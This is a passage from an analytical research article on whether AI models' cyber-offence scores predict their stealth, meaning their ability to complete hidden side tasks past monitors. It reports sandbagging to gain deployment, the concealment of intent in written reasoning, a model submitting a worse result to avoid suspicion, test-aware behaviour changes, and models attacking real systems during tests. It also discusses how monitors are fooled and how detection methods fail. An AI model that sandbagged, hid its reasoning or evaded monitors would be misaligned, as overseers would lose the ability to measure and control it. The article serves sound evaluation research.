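| Comparison on LinuxArena | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.1 | Ratio |
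|---|---|---|---|
| Each model against the monitor of its time, without extended reasoning | 15% | 22% | About 1.5 |
| Each model against the monitor of its time, with extended reasoning | 15% | 13.9% | About 0.9 |
| Both models against the newer monitor | About 7–14%, inferred from the ratio | 13.9–22% | 1.6–2.1 |

Measuring each model against the monitor of its time suits Anthropic's Claim 1, but forecasting how fast the models' own ability is growing requires measuring them all against a single monitor. An evaluator who used the figures in the second row would conclude that Mythos 5.1 was slightly less stealthy than its predecessor, when it was considerably stealthier.

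Evaluators who kept the older model's transcripts can give them to the new monitor instead of re-running the model. The model's actions are the same, so any change in the share flagged must come from the monitor. This takes much less compute, but it misses any adjustment the model would have made if it had known about the better monitor. It also can't correct for weak prompts, which affect the model's actions.

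Re-testing only one older model is risky because a new monitor may be much better at catching one model and only slightly better at catching another. Re-testing three or four would show whether the new monitor changes their scores by roughly the same amount. The evaluator could instead keep one monitor unchanged for years, but the best models would eventually fool it so easily that they all scored near the maximum.

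The cyber score and the stealth rate should also come from the same version of the model. According to thezvi, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Taking one score from each version would add another error unrelated to hacking or stealth.

### Why a model that can scheme might hide its hacking skill

Better testing helps only if the model cooperates, and a model with a hidden aim might have a specific reason to do badly on hacking tests. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because it was so good at hacking. If wide deployment would serve a model's aim, a low cyber score would help by making that deployment more likely.

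Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which suggests that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The report also notes that a person might instruct a model to underperform, or that a model might score badly because it was unwilling to behave dishonestly during the test. A deliberately low score therefore does not prove that a model is misaligned.

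To sandbag successfully, a model has to fail believably and keep its intention out of its written reasoning, which takes some of the same skills as other covert action. Models differ greatly in this ability. In OpenAI's test, Astra hid most of its deliberate errors from the monitor that saw only its reasoning, while Sol hid almost none. A low cyber score is therefore weaker evidence of low ability when the model is better at hiding.

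The indicator could therefore work well for models that aren't scheming and fail for one that is. Past data wouldn't reveal this failure. If every model in a study tried its best, the study would show only how cyber ability relates to stealth among honest models, while a dishonest model could score anywhere up to its true ability on the cyber test. If it also underperformed on the stealth test, its two low scores would fit the usual correlation, and it would look like an ordinary weak model.

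However, sandbagging can only lower a score. A high cyber score is still good evidence of hacking skill, provided the model did not memorise the solutions or cheat, so warnings that rely on high scores are fairly safe from sandbagging. Sandbagging does undermine attempts to rule out stealth with a low score.

### Auditing transcripts

The easiest check is to read what the model wrote during the tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took 300 random transcripts from its automated cyber tests and 500 from tests of whether the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon. The 500 came from a "helpful-only" version, which wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Another AI model graded each transcript for signs that the tested model had sandbagged or considered it.

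No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. One transcript from the helpful-only version scored above 2 for general strangeness because the model made a formatting error and then produced gibberish. Anthropic saw no sign that this was deliberate.

If the grader could reliably recognise sandbagging, finding none in 300 cyber transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in at most about 1% of such transcripts. Sandbagging that rare would hardly change the score, so the sample is large enough. The main uncertainty is whether the grader would recognise a skilled sandbagger. Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, so a clean transcript is weaker evidence that it tried than it would be for most older models.

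An earlier audit using this method found one case of behaviour related to sandbagging. For the April system card, Anthropic graded 1,000 transcripts from Mythos Preview's dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher reviewed the 20 that scored high enough to cause concern. In one, the model had found an unfair way to get a nearly perfect result on an AI research task and deliberately submitted a worse one. Its stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable, so Anthropic did not consider it a central example of sandbagging.

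In four other transcripts, the model found a way to cheat, declined to use it on ethical grounds and accepted a lower score. The audit found these cases because the model wrote about its choices, so it might have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it.

### The auditing games

A stricter test of detection methods uses models that are known to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by AISI, one team built such models and another tried to find them.

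The red team trained two sandbaggers and three honest models for the main game. The sandbaggers were *password-locked*, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The honest models could score no more than 5 points below the models they were made from. All five could have odd habits, such as switching languages, which did not affect their scores but might make an honest model look suspicious.

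The blue team did not know which of the five models were sandbagging. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified only one model correctly. It labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers and missed one of the two real sandbaggers. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Random guessing would have got 2.5 right on average.

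Transcript reading failed mainly because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary. Probes did better, correctly indicating deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But the odd habits also triggered them in honest models, and the blue team struggled to decide which readings to trust.

Training was the most useful method. After fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Training on a different test, where the model had not been sandbagging, did not work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. But training on one answer sometimes improved honest models too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

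Taylor and colleagues distinguish between detecting sandbagging and removing it. Removal matters more for a forecasting study, because the evaluator needs to know how well a model can hack, whether or not it was holding back. Fine-tuning sometimes raises honest models' scores as well, so fine-tuning only the models suspected of sandbagging would give them an unfair advantage. The evaluator should fine-tune every model in the study and compare only the scores after training.

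It is unclear how well this training would work on hacking tests. Taylor and colleagues used questions with clear correct answers and built both sandbaggers from the same model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A cyber range takes hours and has no single correct answer to demonstrate. For the hardest exploit challenges, nobody may have a correct solution to train on, and training on solutions to easier challenges could fail if those count as a different test. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ability may be easier to recover from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags because of its own goals.

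However, their game was harder than reality in one respect. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that had to work out when and how to fail might leave more evidence in its reasoning.

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a developer's best model, so the developer usually has to run this check. Developers may be reluctant to run it on stealth tests, because training a model to succeed at them would make it better at covert sabotage. An evaluator may therefore have a cyber score from a fine-tuned model but a stealth rate from prompting alone, which would tend to understate the model's stealth ability relative to its cyber ability.

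### Models that suspect a test

A model is more likely to sandbag effectively if it knows when it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 says it suspects it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do, and tools that read a model's internal activity show the same pattern. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from Anthropic's automated behavioural audits. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, its internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

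Those audits test behaviour rather than hacking skill, and the increase doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's cyber scores are too low. cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A capture-the-flag hacking exercise is also easy to recognise as a test, and nearly every strong model probably does. The models are therefore more likely to differ in how they respond than in whether they notice.

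A simple experiment can measure how much a model's behaviour changes when it is told that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, with and without an added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7% but had little or no effect on Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also concerns willingness to cheat rather than ability. Still, the result would make an evaluator worry about a cyber score, because it suggests that one sentence about a test's purpose can greatly change how a model behaves.

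Evaluators could adapt the method to hacking tests by running the same challenges with different statements about the consequences, for instance that a high score will lead to tighter restrictions or that the results are only for practice. A model that tries its best should score about the same each time. A clear drop when the model is told that success will bring restrictions would be strong evidence of strategic underperformance. No drop would be weaker evidence of honesty, since the model might not believe either statement.

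A model can also get a higher cyber score because it suspects it is being tested. In several incidents in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking tests after a configuration error connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that believes nothing is at stake may attack more freely than it otherwise would. If another model is more cautious, their scores will differ even if they hack equally well.

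### Refusals and safety filters

Refusals lower scores without any deception. A model may decline to attack a system because its developer trained it to, and a safety filter may interrupt a model that would have continued. The score then measures the safeguards as well as the model's skill.

Filters matter especially for Anthropic's models, because the company releases the same underlying model in two forms. For its September card, Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. The public version, Fable 5.1, passes a cyber request to the older Opus 4.8 when its filters block it. Every cyber test consistently triggered these filters, so Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on the tests.

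This could produce a false exception to the rule that models that are bad at hacking are also bad at hiding. If an outside group ran a hacking test and a stealth test on Fable 5.1, and the filters interrupted only the hacking test, the group would record an older model's cyber score beside Fable 5.1's stealth rate. Fable 5.1 would then look like a stealthy model that can't hack.

The public scores of the previous version, Fable 5, had similar problems. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included Opus 4.8's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Artificial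 Analysis included those answers in the total. Filters can therefore also distort the measure of general capability that evaluators need for comparison.

The rule for scoring interrupted challenges can affect the result as much as the model does. Suppose a model could solve 60% of the challenges in a test, but a filter interrupts half of them at random and hands them to a fallback model that solves 20%. The score is 40% if the fallback's answers count, 30% if interruptions count as failures, and 60% if the evaluator excludes the interrupted challenges. Excluding them gives the correct score here only because the filter interrupts at random. A real filter is more likely to block the most clearly offensive tasks, so the remaining tasks would not be representative of the test.

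The best solution is to test with the filters off. If this isn't possible, the evaluator should treat the cyber score as missing rather than low. Filters can also change between versions. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security, so some public cyber scores could rise even if the underlying model had not improved.

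Some filters may be invisible to testers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes a safeguard that Anthropic announced with Fable in June 2026. It would silently degrade the model's answers if a classifier detected use of the model for frontier AI development. The safeguard did not cover hacking, but an outside tester who met a similar one on a cyber test could easily mistake the degraded answers for inability. Testers should ask the developer which filters were active, and repeat a few challenges on an unfiltered version if the developer will provide one.

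Refusals can affect stealth tests too. Mythos Preview refused some SHADE-Arena tasks more often than other models did. Anthropic found that these refusals had not lowered Mythos Preview's best achievable stealth rate, because no model Anthropic tested had ever completed those tasks unnoticed. That reasoning will no longer hold once a model completes one of them unnoticed, so the evaluator should repeat the check for each new model.

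### Distortions and checks

The table lists the distortions that an evaluator should check for before calculating a correlation.

| Distortion | Score it moves | Direction | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small token budget | Cyber, especially for newer models | Down | Use a common large budget and record when each success comes |
| Stopping early | Cyber | Down | Run every model with and without urging it to continue |
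| Poor prompts | Stealth, by different amounts for different models | Down | Search equally hard for each model, separately on each test |
| Reporting the best of many prompts | Stealth | Up | Choose the prompt on one set of attempts and score it on another |
| Maximum reasoning effort | Stealth, for some models | Down | Try several effort settings |
| Stronger monitor | Stealth | Down | Re-run several older models, or give their stored transcripts to the new monitor |
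| Different versions of the model | Either | Either | Run both tests on the same version |
| Sandbagging | Cyber, and possibly stealth | Down | Fine-tune every model on correct examples from the test; use audits and probes as weaker checks |
| Suspecting a test | Either | Either | Repeat the test with different statements about its purpose and consequences |
| Refusals by the model | Both | Down | Count them separately and test a helpful-only version |
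| Safety filters | Cyber, and sometimes general capability | Usually down | Turn the filters off, or treat the score as missing |

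## Comparing scores across successive model releases

The most direct way to test for early warning is to order a developer's models by release date and see whether their hacking and stealth scores rise together. Anthropic's 2026 system cards suit this best because the company runs both kinds of test on most of its new models. From Mythos 5 onwards, each Mythos model shares its weights with a Fable model, so this comparison treats each pair as one model.

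### Seven releases side by side

The stealth columns below use results from September, when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 and its comparison models against a single monitor after an automated search for better prompts. The text of the Mythos 5.1 system card gives rates for only a few models, so the other cells show the order that the text states or implies. The row for Mythos 5.2, which came out two months later, relies on thezvi's account of its system card.

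| Model (2026 release) | ExploitBench, average capabilities out of 16 | ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 trials | LinuxArena stealth rate | SHADE-Arena stealth rate, reasoning visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (7 April) | 9.90 | – | 181 | Mythos 5.1's rate is 1.6–2.1 times as high | 16–17% |
| Opus 4.8 (28 May) | 5.56 | 2 | 22 | Not above Mythos Preview | Below Mythos Preview |
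| Mythos 5 (9 June) | 10.80 | 132 | 221 | Not above Mythos Preview | Below Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 5 (30 June) | 4.18 | 0 | – | Near zero | Below Mythos Preview |
| Opus 5 (24 July) | 10.14 | 99 | 131 | Not above Mythos Preview | Below Mythos Preview |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | 12.61 | 222 | 245 | About 22% without extended reasoning, 13% with it | 16–17% |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Near the maximum | – | – | Stronger covert capabilities, no figure | Stronger covert capabilities, no figure |

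The ExploitBench averages come from runs in which the test software prompted a model to continue if it stopped early. Mythos Preview had three attempts at each flaw, while the other models had five. Mythos Preview's Firefox figure is converted from the 72.4% success rate Anthropic reported in April, when the setup may have differed slightly.

The headline stealth rates in the separate cards would make Opus 5 and Mythos Preview look equally stealthy. Anthropic reported a rate of roughly 4–5% on SHADE-Arena for Mythos Preview in April and for Opus 5 in July. But it also said in July that Opus 5 was still well below Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview must have scored well above 5% in the runs used for that comparison.

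The models' ranking has been more stable than their rates. In tests against an older monitor, Anthropic ranked Mythos Preview above Mythos 5 in June and above Opus 5 in July. Neither had overtaken it by September, after a change of monitor and a new search for prompts. The analysis below therefore mostly uses ranks.

### Agreement at the top and bottom

The ExploitBench column alone could have been used to identify the stealthiest and least stealthy models. Sonnet 5 produced no full exploits in 410 runs, and its LinuxArena rate stayed near zero whichever prompt Anthropic used. Opus 4.8 produced two full exploits and improved the least of the models that became stealthier with better prompts.

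At the other end, Mythos 5.1 had the highest scores on both ExploitBench and LinuxArena until Mythos 5.2 passed it. Mythos 5.2 almost certainly belongs at the top of the cyber ranking. Help Net Security also reports that a security firm found that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tested.

This agreement is easy to get because the gap between the groups is large. Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56 capabilities on ExploitBench, and the next model up averaged 9.90. Anthropic (2026) judged in the Opus 4.8 system card that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said the same of Sonnet 5 relative to its Opus and Mythos models. Weaker models tend to do worse on most tests, so their low scores on these two are little evidence of a specific link between hacking and hiding.

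### Mythos 5 hacked better than Mythos Preview but hid worse

The strong models are more informative, and their cyber and stealth scores agree less closely. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as only modestly above Mythos Preview on skills such as exploit development. On SHADE-Arena, however, Mythos 5's stealth rate was near zero when the monitor could read its reasoning. A search for better prompts raised the rate to 9.2%, which still did not clearly exceed what Mythos Preview had achieved without one.

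Mythos 5 attempted the hidden task in nearly every run and was the only model that never refused when using extended reasoning, but its written reasoning revealed the task to the monitor. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, Mythos 5's stealth rate was 14.4% and Mythos Preview's was 15.5%, a difference far too small to matter on 24 tasks. These results suggest that the two models were about equally good at completing the task through actions that looked innocent, and that Mythos 5 was worse at controlling what it wrote.

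By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported, in findings that Anthropic reproduced in the same card, that Mythos 5 was more capable than Mythos Preview of completing harmful side tasks undetected. Against a weak monitor that judged actions, Mythos 5 completed over 60% of the side tasks, and the monitor's AUROC was below 60%. AUROC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A medium-strength monitor did substantially better.

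Anthropic thinks different tasks and monitoring setups most likely explain the disagreement. Much of it could come from the difference between hiding in actions and hiding in written reasoning. AISI also tested how well models control their written reasoning, and Mythos Preview scored 78% to Mythos 5's 64%, in line with Anthropic's view. Mythos 5, the better hacker, may therefore have been worse at hiding in its reasoning but at least as good at hiding in its actions, the skill that hacking practice is more likely to improve. That would fit the earlier prediction about monitors that see only actions, but this explanation came after the results and rests on two closely related models.

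### Opus 5 completed more hidden tasks without escaping the monitor

Whether Opus 5 is another exception depends on which cyber test is used. On ExploitBench, it averages 0.24 more capabilities per flaw than Mythos Preview, or about 10 more out of 656 across the 41 flaws, which is a poor basis for ranking one above the other. On Firefox 147, Mythos Preview was well ahead, with 181 full exploits to Opus 5's 131.

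The published CyScenarioBench scores for Opus 5 and Mythos Preview are not directly comparable. Anthropic reports 33.7% for Opus 5 on a subset of nine challenges, while Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview. Other models scored much higher on Anthropic's subset than in Epoch AI's list: 47.0% instead of 36.7% for Mythos 5, and 24.4% instead of 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Scaling up Mythos Preview's score by the same proportions would give 37–43%, above Opus 5's score.

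AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as both Mythos models. Opus 5 solved *The Last Ones* in 8 of 10 attempts. It reached step 22 of 23 on *Doing Life*, a similar range with some basic security. This was one step further than any earlier model, but Opus 5 averaged fewer steps there than either Mythos model. On the industrial range, *Cooling Tower*, it averaged more steps than Mythos 5 but fewer than Mythos Preview.

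Whether Mythos 5 is an exception therefore depends on the cyber measure. Mythos Preview ranks first on *Cooling Tower*, as it does in Anthropic's stealth tests, so Mythos 5 is not an exception on that measure, but it is on Firefox 147. AISI says its ranges record detections without acting on them, so it may already have alert counts that would allow a better comparison of these three models.

The change from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is clearer. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. On the OSS-Fuzz test, the share of targets where the model found a flaw rose from 38.5% to 79.4%. Anthropic reported in July that Opus 5 also completed LinuxArena's hidden tasks more often than recent Opus models did. But the monitor caught nearly all of those attempts, so the stealth rate was below 1%.

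So hacking skill and completion rose together while concealment hardly changed, as expected if technical competence is the main thing the two kinds of test have in common. The better prompts used in September probably raised Opus 5's rate somewhat, since they raised the rate of every comparison model except Sonnet 5. Even so, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its first model to do better than Mythos Preview on covert capability, so Opus 5 had not surpassed Mythos Preview.

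### Did hacking scores rise first?

Cyber scores give early warning in the literal sense only if they rise before stealth scores do. One way to check is to compare when each score set a new record among Anthropic's models. Each new Mythos model set an ExploitBench record, in April, June, September and November. Stealth records came in April, September and November.

Mythos 5 set a cyber record in June, and 12 weeks later Mythos 5.1 set both the next stealth record and another cyber record. The ExploitBench average rose by 0.9 from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 and by 1.8 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Cyber gains may come before stealth gains, or the two may rise at the same time and June's improvement was too small to show up in stealth.

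The April release fits a simultaneous rise better. Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development and also the stealthiest model Anthropic had tested. An evaluator watching for full exploits would have had no warning from earlier Claude models. Those models could already trigger many of the flaws, which was a warning sign, but they all scored near zero on stealth. Their scores didn't indicate which release would be stealthier.

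Every stealth record came in a release that also set a cyber record, so there is no sign that cyber scores *lag* stealth scores. This evidence is also weak. Predicting a stealth record whenever a release set an ExploitBench record would have been right three times out of four, but ignoring cyber scores and predicting one for every new Mythos model would have given exactly the same predictions.

Release dates also show timing only roughly. The four Mythos models were released 9, 12 and about 10 weeks apart, and these comparisons use one cyber result and one stealth result for each model, both from around its release. If hacking ability typically appeared a month before stealth, both would usually show up first in the same release and seem to have appeared simultaneously.

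Developers could get a finer record from snapshots, the copies of a model that they save at intervals during training. Running both tests on the same snapshots would show which ability appeared first within a single model. Anthropic already tests snapshots for some purposes, and it gave AISI early snapshots of Opus 5. Evaluators would need to repeat the same search for prompts on each snapshot, since otherwise stealth could seem to appear late only because nobody had looked hard enough for it earlier.

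### What a rank correlation can prove

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for opposite ones. It suits this table because many of the stealth results are only an order. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then:

> rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The ranks below cover the six models released by September. Opus 4.8's stealth rank is an inference from how little it gained from better prompts. The order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on stealth is a guess.

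| Model | ExploitBench rank | LinuxArena rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Opus 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 6, so the rank correlation is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Reversing the guessed order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5 lowers it to 0.77. Adding Mythos 5.2 in first place in both rankings raises the correlation to 0.89, or to 0.86 with the guessed order reversed.

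Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The usual way to put an interval around a correlation *r* is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. For r = 0.80 and seven models, z is 1.10 and the standard error is 0.5. The 95% interval for z runs from about 0.12 to 2.08, which converts back to correlations of about 0.12 to 0.97. The true correlation could be almost perfect or so weak that cyber scores would be useless for forecasting. Intervals for rank correlations are, if anything, slightly wider.

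Most of the correlation also comes from the two weak models. It falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 among the four strongest of the six, and is negative among Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 alone. Three or four models are too few to prove anything, but the drop matters because an early warning has to work among strong models. It is already clear without one that Sonnet 5 is less dangerous than Mythos 5.1.

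Small changes in the inputs shift the correlation enough that an evaluator could honestly report anything from a moderate link to a nearly perfect one. If Mythos 5 ranked above Mythos Preview on stealth, as AISI found, the six-model correlation would rise from 0.83 to 0.94. Replacing ExploitBench with Firefox 147 means dropping Sonnet 5, which has no Firefox score in the table. Across the remaining five models, the correlation is 0.6–0.7 with ExploitBench and 0.7–0.9 with Firefox 147.

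### Related releases count for less than their number

The interval of 0.12 to 0.97 assumes that the seven models are unrelated, but four are Mythos models, two are Opus models, and all seven come from the same company. Suppose Anthropic had changed its training between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a way that made models more persistent, and that this raised both hacking and stealth scores. Mythos 5.2 would presumably inherit the change and also score high on both. The two models would then seem to be separate evidence for the link, even though one training change had raised the scores of both.

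Counting successive releases as separate models makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. With six models, 21 of the 720 possible orderings give a rank correlation at least as high as the observed 0.83, so chance alone would produce such a result about 3% of the time. Adding Mythos 5.2 lowers that to 0.6%, or 31 of 5,040 orderings. This makes the evidence look nearly five times as strong, though all that happened is that a company improved its best model and the new version scored higher on both cyber offence and scheming.

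We can't calculate exactly how many unrelated models these seven count as. If they counted as five, the interval around a correlation of 0.80 would run from about −0.28 to 0.99, which includes zero. At an observed correlation of 0.80, an evaluator would need about 27 unrelated models to show that the true correlation was above 0.6. Anthropic can't supply these alone, even with more releases, because its models are related to one another.

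The September stealth scores also depend on one of the models in the table, because Opus 4.8 served as the monitor. It might judge its own attempts, or those of other Claude models, too leniently. Anthropic has checked whether its models grade bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. Mythos 5.1 was the first since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of only 0.1 points on a ten-point scale. A large distortion is therefore unlikely, though the check does not cover a model that recognises Claude's style without being told.

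### A check across developers

Models from another company are more informative here than further Claude releases. The best available check pairs CyScenarioBench scores, which Irregular considers comparable between developers, with results from AISI's test of how well a model controls its written reasoning. Both are available for three Claude models and two OpenAI models. The Claude cyber scores are those listed by Epoch AI, because Anthropic's own come from the smaller subset.

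| Model | CyScenarioBench | Control of written reasoning (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 93% |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 64% |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% | 78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 30% |

The two tests rank the five models in the same order except that Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview swap places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Sol is probably the most informative model, because it shares no known lineage with the Claude models yet falls between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on both tests. The Pearson correlation is about 0.87, but with only five models its 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.99.

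AISI tested the two companies' models at different times and may have changed its prompts in between. That could affect the comparison, because AISI found that better prompts made a large difference for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 but not for Mythos Preview. Controlling written reasoning is also only one part of stealth, and general capability could produce the same pattern.

OpenAI's figures for this skill also rise in the expected order from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol to Astra, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. The pattern does not hold on full stealth tasks, because Astra's clear lead over Sol was against a monitor that read only reasoning, and a sensitive monitor with full access caught nearly everything. Google provides only one early data point, Gemini 3 Pro, which scored zero on CyScenarioBench and solved one of four stealth challenges.

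Running Astra on LinuxArena with Anthropic's monitor and an equally thorough search for prompts would be a much stricter test. Astra's CyScenarioBench score is well above those listed for Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, so if hacking skill predicts stealth across companies, Astra's stealth rate should at least exceed theirs. This prediction could easily fail, because OpenAI found Astra easier to catch than the weaker Sol on one SHADE-Arena task.

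## Removing the effect of general capability

The Claude releases that hacked better were mostly stealthier too, but general capability alone could explain that. To show that hacking skill has its own link to stealth, an evaluator has to compare models of equal general capability. Models rarely match exactly, so the usual method is to predict each model's cyber score from its general capability and subtract the prediction from the actual score, which leaves the *cyber residual*. A positive residual means the model hacks better than its general capability suggests. The evaluator then does the same for stealth and checks whether models with high cyber residuals also have high stealth residuals.

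### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor explained it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test results. The share is higher in AI models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found only one factor larger than random data would produce. That factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark's loading on it (roughly, its correlation with the factor) was above 0.76. In a smaller recent analysis, Krakauer used a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of test scores that varies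 most across models. For 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, that average accounted for 90% of the variation.

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small difference. If hacking and stealth were like a typical pair of related skills, most of the correlation between them would come from general capability.

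### What inflates the factor

Some of the 90% comes from release dates. Later models tend to score higher than early ones on every test, so mixing the two makes any pair of tests correlate. Epoch AI gives the same warning about benchmarks whose results span several years. When Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from each benchmark, the share fell from 90% to 77%. Most of the general factor remained, so release date is a poor substitute for a capability score.

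Model size is another source of inflation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is often a proxy for model size. Kearns proposes estimating size and capability separately, with size as one influence on capability. This criticism is serious for research into what a model's intelligence consists of, but it matters less here because the evaluator wants to remove whatever makes a model better at everything, including its size. A control that captures only size would remove too little. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them, and that difference would stay in both the cyber and the stealth residuals.

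The choice of benchmarks matters more. Haznitrama and colleagues see their own strong factor as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing. In their tests, models' scores on visual pattern puzzles from a human intelligence test hardly correlated (0.09) with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, though at most ten models were tested. Two of Krakauer's five benchmarks are maths tests. A set of maths, science and coding questions could produce a dominant factor even if models differed in many other ways.

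Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one such difference. After the general component, it found a second component, of borderline significance, that is higher for models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths. Hacking and stealth tests are both agentic, meaning that the model acts over many steps with tools, so a model that is unusually good at agentic work would score higher on both than its general capability predicts. The two residuals would then correlate even if no specifically adversarial skill existed.

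### The safetywashing study

Researchers have checked safety tests against general capability since at least 2024, when Ren, Basart and colleagues published *Safetywashing*. They used the word to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale and extracted the first principal component, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Each model's position on this component was its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark.

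About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match what people prefer, had a correlation of 0.79. Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. ANLI, an older test of robustness against deliberately tricky questions, had a correlation of 0.82, even though the argument for treating it as separate from capability sounds much like the one for the jailbreak tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that verbal arguments are a bad guide to what a benchmark measures. That applies to any list of skills that hacking and scheming supposedly share, including this article's earlier predictions about which cyber tasks should correlate with concealment.

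They also tested cybersecurity knowledge with the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. This knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.86, compared with 0.88 for biology and 0.81 for chemistry. The published correlations are negative because the scoring counts dangerous knowledge as unsafe. On this evidence, we can learn about as much about hacking in particular from a biology quiz as from a cybersecurity quiz. Skill at exploit development may be less closely tied to general capability, since it takes much more than knowing facts.

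For most of these benchmarks, a high correlation with general capability is a reason for doubt, because a test of "alignment" that rises with capability may not be measuring alignment. Stealth is itself a capability, so scores on a good stealth test should rise as models improve. A correlation of 0.9 between stealth and general capability would be no reason to distrust the stealth test, but cyber scores would then add little to what general capability already predicts about stealth.

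Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. An early-warning study would need to report two such correlations, one for the cyber score and one for the stealth rate. Readers could then combine these with the raw correlation between the cyber score and the stealth rate to calculate how much of that link general capability does not explain.

### Epoch's capability index

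The evaluator also needs a general score for every model. Averaging benchmark results won't do, because developers run different tests and old tests saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The core is a single equation:

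> predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope, a, determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

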